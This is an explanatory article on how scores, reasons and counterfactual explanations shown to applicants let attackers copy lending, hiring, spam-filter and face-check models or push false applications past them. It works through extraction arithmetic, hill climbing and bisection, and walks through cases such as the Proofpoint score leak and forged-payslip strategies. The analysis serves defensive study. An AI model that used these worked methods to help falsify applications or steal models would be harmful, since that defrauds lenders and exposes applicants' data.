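# How scores and explanations shown to applicants help attackers, and how to reduce the leak

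## What applicants see and what attackers want

Lenders, employers, insurers and identity-checking companies use statistical models to judge applications. The model computes a number, called a score, from the entries in an application (income, debts, work history, perhaps a short video of a face). The score often estimates the probability that a borrower will repay, or that the face in front of the camera belongs to a live person. The firm picks a threshold, the score at which its decision changes from decline to approve, and sends each applicant some kind of message.

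An applicant-facing interface is any channel that carries a model's output to the person being assessed. It can be a web page, an app, a letter, an error message, or data sent to the browser but not displayed. Some interfaces give only the decision. Others give the score, a list of reasons or advice on what to change, because the law requires it or because customers like it. Honest applicants use this information to correct mistakes and avoid hopeless applications. Someone who submits a false application can use it to learn how close the application came to being accepted and which false part to rewrite.

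### From entries to a decision

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells a face check to other businesses, and AWS's *Detecting face liveness* describes how it works. The user takes a short video selfie, and a model computes a score from 0 to 100, which AWS calls a confidence score (research papers often call it a "confidence value"). The score goes to the business's own server, which compares it with a threshold the business has chosen and sends the user an approval or a denial. In the laboratory test behind iBeta's *Amazon Rekognition PAD Level 2 Confirmation Letter* (2023), the device's screen showed "Check Successful" for a score of 50% or more and "Check Unsuccessful" for anything lower.

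Loan models work the same way. A small invented lender, the example lender, keeps the arithmetic short enough to do by hand. It uses three entries:

z = −2 + 0.5 × (income in $10,000s) − 3 × (share of credit limit used) + 0.2 × (years in job)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The first line adds up points. Each $10,000 of income is worth half a point and each year in the job a fifth of a point, while an applicant who has used up the whole credit limit loses three points compared with one who has used none of it. The second line squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1, with z = 0 landing exactly on 0.5. The lender reads the score as the chance of repayment and approves at 0.5 or above. (A real lender would want much better odds, but 0.5 makes for easy sums.)

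This kind of model is a logistic regression, which McBurnett, Turner and colleagues at the credit bureau Equifax describe as easy to compute and understand in *Comparative Analysis of Machine Learning Credit Risk Model Interpretability*. The neural networks they built for comparison take 30 and 56 entries, so a model with three is a toy example. The choice of entries is more realistic. FICO, the US company whose credit scores many lenders buy, bases about 30% of its score on how much a person owes, including the share of available credit in use.

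Suppose an applicant earns $40,000, has used 0.8 of the credit limit and has been in the job for two years. Then z = −2 + 2 − 2.4 + 0.4 = −2, the score is 0.119, and the lender declines. The decision boundary is the set of applications that score exactly at the threshold, which here means those with z = 0, so this applicant's z is 2 too low. Any one of three changes would bring the applicant to the boundary, namely an income of $80,000, credit use of about 0.13, or twelve years in the job.

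How much of this the applicant finds out depends on the format of the reply.

| Format | What it contains | Reply to this applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | The model's number | 0.119 |
| Bare decision | Approve or decline | Declined |
| Reason list | The few main reasons for a refusal | Too much of the credit limit in use |
| Feature-importance explanation | A number for each entry showing how much it moved the score | Income +2.0, credit use −2.4, years in job +0.4 (in points of z) |
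| Counterfactual explanation | A nearby application that the lender would have decided differently | With an income of $80,000, approved |

In the example lender's model, the feature-importance numbers are the terms of the formula. The common methods, LIME and SHAP, compute comparable numbers for models too complicated to split into terms.

### Where the output reaches applicants

Credit-score apps are the most familiar channel. According to myFICO, FICO's consumer site, over 130 financial institutions show customers the same FICO scores they use to manage accounts. FICO's display standard for them includes the three-digit score, the top two factors behind it, and the date of calculation. This channel would be slow for an attacker because FICO suggests monthly or quarterly updates. The score is also based on the customer's real credit file, so an attacker could see the effect of a change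 only after making it.

Pre-approval checks are much faster. On MoneySuperMarket's *Credit card eligibility checker*, a British page, a visitor enters employment status, household income and housing costs. The site looks up the visitor's credit report and shows a score for each card. Other lenders cannot see this "soft" search, and visitors may repeat it as often as they like. Each run is a query, meaning one application or test input submitted to the model, together with the reply.

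According to MoneySuperMarket's *How do the credit card and loan eligibility calculators work?*, a third party, HD Decisions, calculates the score on that page, and the lender still runs a full check when the visitor applies. A visitor who raises their score from 5/10 to 8/10 has therefore learned only about an estimate of the lender's behaviour. At 10/10, the estimate matches the lender's decision, because that score means pre-approval, which guarantees the card.

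MoneySuperMarket explains an 8/10 as meaning that 80% of people with similar finances got approval. That makes it a calibrated score, one whose numbers match how often the event happens. A calibration signal is anything in a reply that lets an attacker work out how far an input is from the threshold, or whether the last change helped. A score can provide this signal without being calibrated. If the example lender displayed the square of its score, the declined applicant would see 0.014 and an applicant right at the threshold would see 0.25. Assuming the original scores were right, the squared ones would be badly off as probabilities of repayment, but they would still rise and fall with the real score, so an attacker could use them just as well. Conversely, a lender that told every applicant "60%" in a population where 60 in 100 repay would be giving a calibrated score that is of no use to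 an attacker.

Some job sites show job seekers match scores. According to its guide, the Resume Evaluator on JobLink, the state of Maine's job site, compares a résumé with a job posting in about 30 seconds and returns an overall score, with 80 to 85 as the ideal range. In the guide's example, the résumé also gets 2/10 for job match, and the tool lists the missing skills beside that score and ranks suggested changes by priority. The job seeker can edit the résumé, upload it again and see how the results have changed. Geographic Solutions' *How Well Do You Match Up to a Job Listing?* describes a similar page, where links beside the match scores lead to the entries that produced them.

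These tools serve a useful purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that LinkedIn was refining its own "job match" feature partly to reduce the flood of applications reaching employers. The tools also don't decide who is hired. JobLink's tool gives advice, and an employer may use a different model. Eightfold, which sells such a model, gives employers a match score from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.5, with an explanation, while candidates who upload a résumé see a list of jobs that may suit them. Even that list could serve as a weak calibration signal if a job appears on it after a candidate edits their résumé.

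The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes model refusal letters for lenders, including one in *Appendix C to Part 1002* for lenders that use a scoring system. It states that the application "did not score a sufficient number of points" and gives sample reasons, such as "Type of occupation" and "Insufficient credit experience". The form omits the applicant's point total under the lender's own system, but it has room for a credit score bought from a bureau, the range of possible scores, and the key factors that lowered the applicant's score.

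A bureau's score is only one input to the lender's decision, and it can mislead applicants who treat it as the decision itself. VentureBeat (2020) described how an Apple Card applicant could get a rejection email giving a credit score of 682, although Apple's website called scores over 660 favourable. Applicants on a consumer forum reported an acceptance at 620. The lender's real threshold was therefore not 660 on that scale.

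Face checks give users feedback while the check is still running. AWS's version asks the person to move into an oval on the screen and hold still while coloured lights play, and a business may let someone who fails try again. AWS Amplify's *Face Liveness*, the documentation for the browser component, lists separate error states for a face too close to the camera, several faces in the frame and a timeout. Most of these errors concern filming conditions and have little to do with whether the face is real, but someone holding up a printed photograph can use them to tell whether the attempt failed at the framing stage or at the final judgement.

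The last channel is data that the page doesn't display but that applicants can reach through its code. In the AWS sample code, the business's server turns the score into a live or not-live flag, and only the flag needs to reach the browser. Other designs have leaked more. In April 2021, the security news site KrebsOnSecurity reported that the researcher Bill Demirkapi, while looking for a student loan, had found a call to an Experian API in the code of a lender's eligibility page. Lenders' software uses the API to request credit scores from the bureau. Anyone could query it directly without a password, and it accepted all zeros as a date of birth. For each person, it returned a credit score and up to four "risk factors", such as "Too many consumer finance company accounts". Experian had that connection closed, but Demirkapi suspected that hundreds or even thousands of other companies used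 the same API and that many might have the same leak.

### Three things an attacker may be after

Evasion means changing an input so that the model approves what it should decline. A borrower who types $80,000 instead of $40,000 into the example lender's form is attempting evasion. In a face check, the input is a video. AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness* lists the usual fakes: printed photos, masks, and pre-recorded or deepfake videos that bypass the camera. In its 2023 test, iBeta made 750 attempts on one phone model, 150 with each of five kinds of fake, and none passed. The test covered only fakes presented to the camera, so it doesn't show whether videos that bypass the camera would pass.

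In extraction, the attacker wants the model itself or a working copy built from its outputs. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) describes the procedure for refused loans, insurance claims and job applications. The attacker sends a query, records the decision and any explanation, uses them to choose the next query, and trains a copy, called a surrogate, on everything collected. Companies worry about this because much of a proprietary model's competitive value depends on its secrecy. A fraudster can also test thousands of false applications on the surrogate without sending any to the lender.

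The usual measure of a surrogate is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which it and the lender's model give the same decision. Fidelity differs from accuracy because a surrogate can predict repayment about as well as the lender's model and still disagree with it on many applicants. Such a surrogate is a poor guide to what the lender will approve.

An attacker may also want private data about other people. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of 25 studies of attacks that exploit explanations, separates three roles that discussions often merge: the caller who sends the query, the person whose data the explanation concerns, and the adversary. In one attack it covers, the adversary first submits made-up applications to learn how SHAP numbers vary with the entries, then obtains a stranger's explanation and uses it to work out that person's entries. With the example lender, anyone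 who knows that income has a weight of 0.5 per $10,000 and sees "income +2.0" on someone else's report can divide 2.0 by 0.5 to find that the person earns $40,000. Limiting queries does little to prevent this, because the sensitive information is in the report itself.

Another attack in the review uses the distance between a person's record and its counterfactual explanation to infer whether the record was in the model's training data. On a home-equity lending dataset, one version identified about 5% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In several tests on other datasets, the attack did little better than guessing. Oksuz and colleagues leave evasion out of their review, so the evidence concerns copied models and exposed data and applies only indirectly to false applications.

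### True changes, false changes and what each costs

Suppose two applicants get a score of 2/10 from JobLink and both add classroom assistance to their résumés. One spent a year as a classroom aide and forgot to mention it, while the other has never worked in a school. They make the same edit and get the same new score. Only the second applicant's edit is evasion, because the entry is false, but nothing in the exchange with JobLink distinguishes the two.

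With the example lender, the difference shows up later. A borrower who pays the card down from 0.8 of the limit to 0.13 and one who enters an income of $80,000 both reach the threshold, but the first owes less while the second has the same income and debts as before. MoneySuperMarket's tips for people with low scores (pay on time, reduce debt) are meant for the first kind of borrower, as are the reasons McBurnett and colleagues want credit models to produce. Many ordinary applicants fall between the two, adjusting whatever the model measures without lying outright.

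How much the second borrower can falsify depends on where each entry comes from. On a page archived in March 2021, Apple listed the inputs to Apple Card decisions as the applicant's credit score, the credit report and "the income you report". A credit bureau supplies the first two, and the applicant types in the third. Citi's *What Does it Mean to Be Pre-Qualified for a Credit Card?* describes the same mixture, in which the applicant provides income and monthly housing costs and a soft inquiry supplies the rest.

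A false income may fail verification during the full application. The CFPB's checklist of reasons for refusal includes both "Unable to verify income" and "Unable to verify employment". But MoneySuperMarket asks for no paperwork at the eligibility stage, so a fraudster can try different incomes there for free, then pay for one set of forged payslips showing the figure that worked.

Attackers find it harder to change entries that the lender looks up. The example lender takes income and years in the job from the form, and the share of credit used from the bureau. To vary that share, an attacker needs several credit files, which in practice means using accomplices or stolen identities. Zhong and colleagues' simulated attacker can set any entry to any value, so query counts from such experiments make attacks look easier than they are against a lender that checks entries.

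### Counting replies

A query budget is the number of queries an attacker can make before the firm steps in or the money or identities run out. It varies widely between channels. Soft searches are free, and lenders can't see them. Each full application leaves a "hard" search on the credit file, and too many of those lower the applicant's credit score. An attack that needed 1,000 replies would take one customer 83 years on a credit-score app that updates monthly.

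The number of replies an attack needs depends just as heavily on their format. Oksuz and colleagues cite an experiment by Milli and colleagues on a model that recognises handwritten digits. A copy trained on the model's answers alone took 1,000 queries to reach 95% accuracy. When each reply also showed how sensitive the output was to every part of the input, 10 queries were enough. No lender sends replies quite like that, but the formats in the table above differ in the same way, and the question for each is how many replies an attacker has to collect.

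## What exact scores give away

When a lender shows applicants its exact score, an attacker needs very few replies. For the example lender, four replies are enough to work out the whole formula with a pocket calculator. An attacker who only wants one false application approved needs just three, including the approval itself.

### Four replies and four unknowns

Suppose the attacker knows that the example lender uses a logistic regression on income, credit use and years in the job, but doesn't know its three weights or its constant. The attacker starts from the application the lender declined earlier ($40,000, 0.8 of the credit limit, two years in the job) and submits three variations, changing one entry each time.

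To get from a score p back to z, the attacker takes its log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Application | Score shown | Log-odds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000, 0.8 of limit, 2 years | 0.1192 | −2.000 | |
| Income raised to $50,000 | 0.1824 | −1.500 | +0.500 |
| Credit use lowered to 0.7 | 0.1545 | −1.700 | +0.300 |
| Years in job raised to 3 | 0.1419 | −1.800 | +0.200 |

An extra $10,000 of income added 0.5 to z, so the weight on income is 0.5 per $10,000. Cutting credit use by 0.1 of the limit added 0.3, so the weight on credit use is −3. Each year in the job adds 0.2. Subtracting these three contributions from the first application's z gives the constant: −2 − (0.5 × 4) + (3 × 0.8) − (0.2 × 2) = −2. Because the page shows only four decimal places, the attacker actually gets 0.4999, −3.003, 0.2004 and −1.998, which are accurate enough for fraud.

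A logistic regression with d entries has d weights and a constant, and each reply supplies one equation:

w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b = ln(p / (1 − p))

So d + 1 replies are enough to solve for all the unknowns, provided that each query adds something new. Three queries that differ only in income would reveal only the weight on income. The attacker can choose every query in advance, so four accomplices could send one each on the same afternoon. A question with a fixed list of answers, such as occupation, usually enters the model as a separate yes-or-no column for each answer, so d is larger than the number of questions on the form.

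The method depends on guessing the right kind of formula, and one more query shows whether the guess was right. For an applicant with $60,000, half the limit used and five years in the job, the attacker's copy predicts 0.6229. The lender replies 0.6225, so the copy is good. If the lender instead displays the square of its score, as in the earlier example, the same arithmetic produces four wrong numbers, and the resulting copy predicts 0.54 where the page shows 0.39. The attacker then knows that the formula is wrong and can try others on the same five replies without sending more queries.

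Credit use is hard for an attacker to change because it comes from the credit bureau, not the form. An attacker placing only one application can leave it as it is. Its contribution of −2.4 then becomes part of the constant, and three replies are enough to find the formula for that file: z = −4.4 + 0.5 × income + 0.2 × years. For evasion, d is therefore the number of entries the attacker can falsify, which may be much smaller than the number the model uses. Only an attacker who wants to place applications for many different people needs the weights of the other entries.

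### The attacks on Amazon and BigML

In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues introduced this attack and ran it against commercial services. Amazon, BigML and others let a business upload data, train a model and query it for a small fee, and returned precise scores with each decision. The researchers attacked only models they had trained in their own accounts.

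They first tested the attack on their own computers, where they copied logistic regressions with two outcomes using 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies made the same decision as the originals on every test input, and their probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. At Google's price at the time, $0.50 per 1,000 queries, even 113 queries would have cost under ten cents. The amount of data used to train the original did not affect the number of queries needed, so a lender with twenty years of repayment records would lose its model as quickly as one with a single year's.

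The online attacks took more queries. In all four, the copy matched the original on every input that Tramèr and colleagues tested.

| Service | Type of model | Training data | Queries | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Handwritten digits | 650 | 70 seconds |
| Amazon | Logistic regression | Adult (census records) | 1,485 | 149 seconds |
| BigML | Decision tree | German Credit (loan applicants) | 1,150 | 631 seconds |
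| BigML | Decision tree | Steak survey | 4,013 | 2,088 seconds |

The census model took 1,485 queries because Amazon sorted each number into bins before using it. A binned model might give the same points to every age from 30 to 34, then different points at 35. The researchers had to find the edges of the bins by changing one entry little by little until the score jumped. They could then solve the equations as before. The attack cost fifteen cents. Credit scorecards often use bins too, so four queries is the attacker's best case even against a lender with a simple model.

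Neural networks are harder to copy because no simple formula gives their weights. The attacker instead trains a second network until its scores match the replies. In one test on a small network with 2,225 unknown numbers, the copy made the same decision as the original on about 98% of test cases after 1,112 queries, and on 99.96% after 11,125. Each reply contained scores for five possible outcomes. A lender's single score carries less information, so an attacker would probably need more replies to copy a credit network of the same size.

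The German Credit result is the one closest to lending, but the attack works differently because a decision tree has no weights to solve for. The tree puts each application through a series of tests, such as whether income is above $65,000 or the account is older than a year, until it reaches an endpoint, called a leaf, which has a decision and a score. If every leaf has its own score, the score identifies the leaf, so the attacker can see whether two applications reached the same one.

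Suppose a decision tree gives a score of 0.31 to an applicant with an income of $40,000 and 0.72 to an otherwise identical applicant with an income of $120,000. The tree must split on income at a cut-off somewhere between the two. The attacker tries $80,000, sees 0.72 again, and knows that the cut-off lies below $80,000. Each further query halves the gap, so seven queries in total locate the cut-off to within $625. By repeating this for each entry in the application, the attacker learns all the conditions for reaching one leaf. The attacker also finds examples that fall into neighbouring leaves and can continue the search from there.

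The German Credit tree had 26 leaves, and only two of them shared the same decision and score. This method recovered the whole tree in 1,722 queries. The lower count of 1,150 was possible because BigML's service also accepted forms with blank entries and listed the entries the tree had used. The higher figure is therefore a better estimate for a lender that rejects incomplete forms and returns only a decision and a score. The attack works less well when many leaves share a score. The steak-survey tree had 193 leaves but only 28 distinct labels, and without blank entries the copy agreed with it on about 92% of test cases.

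A few thousand queries are easy to send to a service that answers twice a second and accepts any input, but that is a lot of loan applications for someone to submit. The models attacked were also single trees. Many current models add up the outputs of hundreds of trees, and the total doesn't identify a leaf in any one of them.

### Climbing towards the threshold

A borrower who wants one false application approved can use hill climbing, which doesn't require a copy of the model. The borrower changes an entry, keeps the change if the score goes up, undoes it if the score goes down, and repeats. With the example lender, raising the stated income by $10,000 at a time produces scores of 0.1192, 0.1824, 0.2689, 0.3775 and finally 0.5, which is enough for approval.

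The borrower can also skip the intermediate steps of that climb. The first step raised the log-odds by 0.5 and the threshold is 2 away, so four steps should be enough to reach it. Calculating from the rounded scores gives a required income of $80,012, and the third query is the successful application. This shortcut uses the logistic formula, but plain hill climbing would also work on the squared score.

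Scores help an attacker most when an application is far from the threshold. A borrower who sees only the decision is declined at incomes of $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $70,000, and can't tell whether income matters. If the score is shown, an applicant with z = −6 sees it rise from 0.0025 to 0.0041 after adding $10,000 of income, and learns that more income helps. The score is less of an advantage close to the threshold, because a small change there can flip the decision.

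An attacker who can change several entries will want to know which of them moves the score fastest. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. The attacker can't compute it without the formula, but can estimate it by making a small change h to one entry at a time:

rate for entry i ≈ (score after adding h to entry i − score before) / h

This is a finite-difference estimate, and the four replies in the first table are enough to calculate it. The estimated rates are about 0.063 for each $10,000 of income, −0.353 for going from none of the credit limit to all of it, and 0.023 for each year in the job. The true rates at that point are 0.053, −0.315 and 0.021. The estimates are too large in magnitude because the curve gets steeper as it rises. Averaging the estimates from one step up and one step down brings the income figure to 0.053, but takes another query.

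The attacker then has to weigh these rates against how hard each lie is to get away with. The example applicant would be approved with a stated income of $80,000, or with $60,000 and seven years in the job. The second version needs two false entries, but each is smaller, and a $60,000 payslip may be easier to pass off for someone in that line of work. An attacker who sees scores can work out such combinations from a handful of replies, rather than by the trial and error needed when only the decision is shown.

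Some models make it harder for an attacker to raise the score step by step than the example lender's formula, in which more income always helps, whatever the other entries are. A neural network may have points where no single change raises the score but two changes together would. A decision tree gives the same score across a whole leaf, so small changes often have no effect, and the attacker has to try larger ones with little guidance on how large to make them.

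### Searching on a copy

An attacker who has extracted a surrogate model can use it for hill climbing instead of querying the lender's model. The lender then sees only the queries used to build the surrogate and, perhaps weeks later, one application that gets through.

Tramèr and colleagues tested how many fewer queries an attacker needs after copying the model, using a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. Earlier researchers had searched for the image that scored highest for a given person, which was a recognisable picture of that person. Searching on the live model took about 20,600 queries for one face, or roughly 800,000 for all 40. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make a copy, then searched on the copy and recovered all 40 faces. The pictures looked the same as those made with the real model.

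Copying the model would have taken twice as many queries as searching directly if there had been only one face, but it took fewer for all 40. The same reasoning probably applies to loans. A single dishonest borrower would do better to search directly, while a group selling approved applications has reason to copy the model first.

### From photographs to loan forms

Most research on score-guided search began with images, where the attacker wants a classifier to mislabel a picture that looks unchanged to a person. A colour photograph of 299 by 299 pixels contains 268,203 numbers, so stepping each one up and down to estimate the gradient once takes over half a million queries. ZOO, an attack from 2017, still estimated the gradient pixel by pixel, but for only a few pixels at a time. In 2018 another group used NES (natural evolution strategies), which nudges the whole image in random directions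 and averages the results. Square Attack, from 2020, uses hill climbing again instead of estimating gradients. It changes a random square patch, keeps the change if the score improves, and tries another.

Loan applications have far fewer entries. For a model with 30 entries, the size of the smaller Equifax network, a finite-difference estimate takes 31 queries. It takes only six if the applicant can falsify just five of the entries. If the model behaves roughly like a logistic regression, one or two estimates should be enough, so that applicant would need perhaps a dozen queries. On a free eligibility page that showed exact scores, this would take less than an hour.

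Forms are also harder to attack than images, because an underwriter can read every entry on a loan form and compare it with the others, while nobody notices when a pixel changes by one part in 255. Recent work on tabular data (rows and columns, as in a loan file) therefore restricts what the attacker may change. *Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) allows only edits that keep numbers within their permitted ranges, keep whole numbers whole, and obey any business rules. The attack fooled a range of models more than 90% of the time, with what the researchers call a small number of queries for each case.

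That attack uses only the model's decisions, which suggests that a capable attacker may not need scores. But it chooses which entries to change by their SHAP values, the feature-importance numbers described earlier. An outsider who sees only approvals and refusals would have to compute these values with a surrogate model or get them from a lender that discloses them.

*CaFA* (2025) produces more realistic changes. It infers rules connecting the entries from a sample of real records, then searches for the change that takes the least effort while obeying them. One of the example applicant's routes to approval was to claim twelve years in the job, which a rule linking age to work history would exclude for a 24-year-old. The attack needs full access to the model, which is a neural network here. An outside attacker would first have to extract a good copy of the model and find a suitable sample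 of records.

According to *TabAttackBench* (2025), query-only attacks that use few queries usually make larger and more noticeable changes than attacks with full access to the model. A loan applicant might, for example, claim an income of $95,000 when $80,000 would have been enough, and the bigger lie is more likely to fail an income check.

Less work has looked specifically at credit. *Adversarial machine learning in microfinance* (2025), a bachelor's thesis from BRAC University in Bangladesh, trained eight models to separate good borrowers from bad ones and ran eight attacks on them, alone and in about 40 combinations. Neural networks without special protection and stacked tree models were among the easier ones to fool. The thesis suggests that ordinary credit models have the same weakness as other models, but its ranking is not a sound basis for choosing a lender's model. None of this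 recent work gives a concrete query count for a credit model that could replace the one for the German Credit tree. That count is for copying a model, with no restriction on what the attacker could enter.

### The Proofpoint case

Researchers have used leaked scores against a real product, though the product was a spam filter. In 2019, Proofpoint's software for screening companies' email was writing its scores into the headers, the technical lines in each message that most people never look at. Pearce and Landers (2019), in *Proofpoint Functional Extraction*, published code for collecting these scores and building a copy of the filter's model.

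A sender wouldn't normally see headers that the recipient's filter added, but these leaked through bounce messages. When someone wrote to an address that didn't exist, the filter could score the email and pass it to the company's mail server, which returned it to the sender with the scores still in the headers.

According to MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, the researchers then sent many emails and collected the scores that came back. They picked one kind of score, "mlxlogscore", from several because it was related to the filter's scores for spam and phishing. It generally ran from 1 to 999, with higher numbers for safer messages. They trained a neural network to predict it from the words in an email, ignoring word order, and used this copy to find out which words mattered. "Calculation", "asset" and "tyson" were among those that raised the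 score, while "software", "99" and "unsub" lowered it. Finally, they wrote malicious emails that got favourable scores from the real filter.

The attack therefore combined both uses of a score. The researchers extracted a surrogate, searched on it offline, and then used the results against the real system. In March 2020 MITRE published the flaw as CVE-2019-20634 in the standard public list of software vulnerabilities, with a low severity rating of 3.7 out of 10.

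Proofpoint's *Response to CVE-2019-20634* (2020) disputes how much the attack could achieve. It describes "mlxlogscore" as an interim score that the product doesn't use directly to block spam. This is a fair objection to the claim that a high score guaranteed delivery, but a weaker one to the method, because an interim score that rises and falls with the final one still shows a spammer which words to use.

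The company also says it updates its spam rules every five minutes, so a copy soon goes out of date. How soon depends on how much the rules change each time. A copy stays right about "unsub", for example, for as long as the word remains a bad sign, even if that is a year. Lenders could hardly use this defence, because they must wait months to see whether borrowers repay before they have much reason to change a model.

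The third point is the strongest. Most customers also ran a newer engine that adjusted its scoring in real time and separately for each recipient, so a batch of collected scores no longer described one fixed model. Scoring each recipient separately suits email, because people differ on which messages they consider junk. A lender would find it much harder to justify giving different scores to two people with identical finances.

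Proofpoint advised customers to reject mail to invalid addresses before it reached the server that sent the bounces. Customers could also remove the score headers, which the company said would not affect how well the product worked. The scores were meant for the customers' technical staff, and the senders had no claim to see them. Removing a score from a credit app is different because the score is meant for the applicant.

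The sources don't quite agree on the outcome. MITRE ATLAS states that the researchers bypassed the filter. The official vulnerability record states more cautiously that an attacker could write emails that score well, with the aim of delivering malicious ones. It seems safe to conclude that leaked scores were enough to build a useful copy. It is less clear how much harmful mail would have reached inboxes, particularly at companies using the newer engine.

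### Attacks on lenders, employers and insurers

None of the 68 case studies in the MITRE ATLAS catalogue at the end of July 2026 involves an outsider using displayed or leaked scores to get a false application accepted, whether by a lender, an employer or an insurer.

Real attackers often seem to get by with guesswork and persistence. One man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California in 2020 and 2021 and collected at least $3.4 million. He passed the identity checks run by the company ID.me by putting photographs of himself in a wig on forged driving licences and then wearing the same wig for the selfie. The account of his case doesn't mention any scores, and he evidently didn't need an optimisation method. In another case, criminals altered company logos on fake websites by hand and fooled one part of a commercial phishing detector, although its other parts still caught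 the sites.

Large-scale extraction does happen when the reward is big enough. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 accounts and 16 million queries, an average of under 700 queries per account, to train their own models on the output of its Claude model. Claude replied in text and was not a loan model, so the case shows only that organisations will spread a copying effort over thousands of accounts.

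The lack of a publicly known attack on a lender is weak evidence that none has occurred. Banks have little reason to publicise frauds that worked. An attack that ran mostly on a surrogate would also leave few traces, perhaps some slightly odd eligibility checks followed by an ordinary-looking default. But the pages that applicants see rarely combine the best conditions for the attack (precise scores, unlimited queries and freely editable entries). MoneySuperMarket's unlimited checks use a coarse scale, while the exact scores in FICO's apps and the Experian leak belonged to real credit files that an attacker couldn't edit at will.

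The nearest documented behaviour comes from inside banks. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013), in *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, studied loan officers whose pay depended on how much they lent. A model made the decision from hard information alone, meaning facts and figures, not the officer's opinion. The officers increasingly ran the same application several times, which moved it over the cut-off. The economists found this by comparing applications just below and just above the cut-off, and by looking at what happened when the bank moved it. Loans that had needed extra attempts were more likely to default.

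Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, used almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications and described the manipulation as widespread. The officers had advantages that an outside applicant lacks, including direct access to the rating system and knowledge of how it worked. The default figures are still relevant to applicants because they show that retrying an application until it passes can cost a lender money. They don't show how much of that cost an exact score would add, since someone who sees only the decision can also keep retrying.

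## What a bare yes or no gives away

A lender can hide its score and tell applicants only the decision. An attacker can still copy the model, but doing so takes more applications. For the example lender, about 30 yes-or-no replies reveal nearly as much as four exact scores. A borrower who wants only one false application approved may need just a few more tries than if the lender showed the score.

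### Halving the gap

An attacker who sees only decisions can still find the boundary by bisection, the same halving search that located a decision tree's cut-offs. The attacker starts with one declined application and one approved one, then repeatedly submits an application halfway between the closest declined and approved pair. Each reply shows which half of the gap contains the boundary.

The example lender would approve its declined applicant ($40,000, 0.8 of the limit used, two years in the job) at an income of $140,000. The search between those two incomes begins like this:

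| Income tried | Reply | Boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | Approved | $40,000 and $90,000 |
| $65,000 | Declined | $65,000 and $90,000 |
| $77,500 | Declined | $77,500 and $90,000 |
| $83,750 | Approved | $77,500 and $83,750 |

After k replies the gap is $100,000 / 2^k, so ten replies narrow it to a $98 range that contains the true figure of $80,000. Similar searches on the other two entries end at credit use of 13.3% and 12 years in the job. The three searches take about 30 replies in all, plus a few to find approved applications to start from.

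If the form accepts only whole years, searching on the job entry gives only a rough boundary, between 11 years (declined) and 12 (approved). The attacker can get a more precise answer by setting the job entry to seven years and searching on income again. The boundary is now at $60,000, so five years in the job are worth $20,000 of income.

Bisection works on any kind of model, because the decision must flip somewhere between a declined application and an approved one. But with a decision tree, the decision may flip several times between the two, and bisection finds only one of those points.

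Bisection is also slower than the attack on exact scores, because each query depends on the previous reply. Ten rounds would take minutes on MoneySuperMarket's eligibility page, where a score of 10/10 counts as a yes. If each query were a full application, the ten hard searches could lower the applicant's credit score and move the boundary while the attacker was still looking for it.

A single dishonest borrower can stop much sooner. The claim of $140,000 is already approved, and further queries only lower the amount, making it easier to support with a forged payslip. The four queries in the table lower it to $83,750. Including the original refusal and the $140,000 application, the borrower needs six replies, compared with three when the lender shows exact scores.

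### A rule without the probabilities

The three boundary points also give the attacker the lender's decision rule. An extra $40,000 of income, a fall of 0.667 in credit use and ten more years in the job each close the same gap. If the size of that gap is 1, then $10,000 of income is worth 0.25, using the whole credit limit costs 1.5, and each year in the job is worth 0.1. The lender approves when:

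0.25 × (income in $10,000s) − 1.5 × (share of credit limit used) + 0.1 × (years in job) ≥ 1

These weights are half the lender's own, but the rule gives the same decision on every application. Multiplying both sides by any positive number leaves the decisions unchanged, so yes-or-no replies can reveal only the ratios of the weights. The attacker can't tell whether the declined applicant's score was 0.27, 0.119 or 0.02. A competitor would want those probabilities to set interest rates according to risk, but a fraudster has little use for them.

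An attacker could also use replies that other people received, such as outcomes posted on a consumer forum. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) shows which further decisions follow from any given set of replies from a linear model, whether or not the attacker chose the queries.

Suppose the example lender declined one person with $60,000, 50% of the limit used and one year in the job, and another with $30,000, 10% of the limit used and three years. It must then also decline anyone halfway between them, with $45,000, 30% of the limit used and two years. If it approves someone with $90,000 and declines someone with $40,000 whose other entries are the same, it must also decline at $20,000. The attacker can work this out without assuming that more income helps. For larger collections, Otto and colleagues check each case with a linear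 program, a routine calculation for a computer.

### Finding the first approval

The attacker needs an approved application before bisection can begin. Getting one is usually easy for a loan, since the attacker can invent someone with a high income and a long work history, or borrow a friend's details. It is harder when most of the entries come from a credit bureau. An applicant with z = −6 who raises the stated income by $10,000 at a time gets eleven more refusals before the first approval.

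In biometric checks, which recognise people by their faces or fingerprints, getting the first acceptance can be the hardest step. *Exploit the Leak* (2023) analyses systems that store a person's data as a string of n symbols and accept any string with at most ε errors. According to the paper, an attacker who sees only yes or no needs 2^(n−ε) steps to find an accepted string by blind search, then at most n + 2ε queries to recover the exact string. For 128 bits with 30 errors allowed, that is about 3 × 10^29 guesses followed by at most 188 queries. An attacker can avoid the blind search by submitting real people's data, because a practical system sometimes mistakes one person for another.

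Attacks that alter a photograph have the same difficulty. Dong, Su and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Decision-based Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, point out that adding random noise to a rejected picture hardly ever gets it accepted. To impersonate someone, they start with a photograph of the victim, which the system already accepts. They gradually change it towards a photograph of somebody else, keeping only the changes the system still accepts. The final picture can look like the other person to a human while the system still matches it to the victim.

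### Copying a model from its decisions

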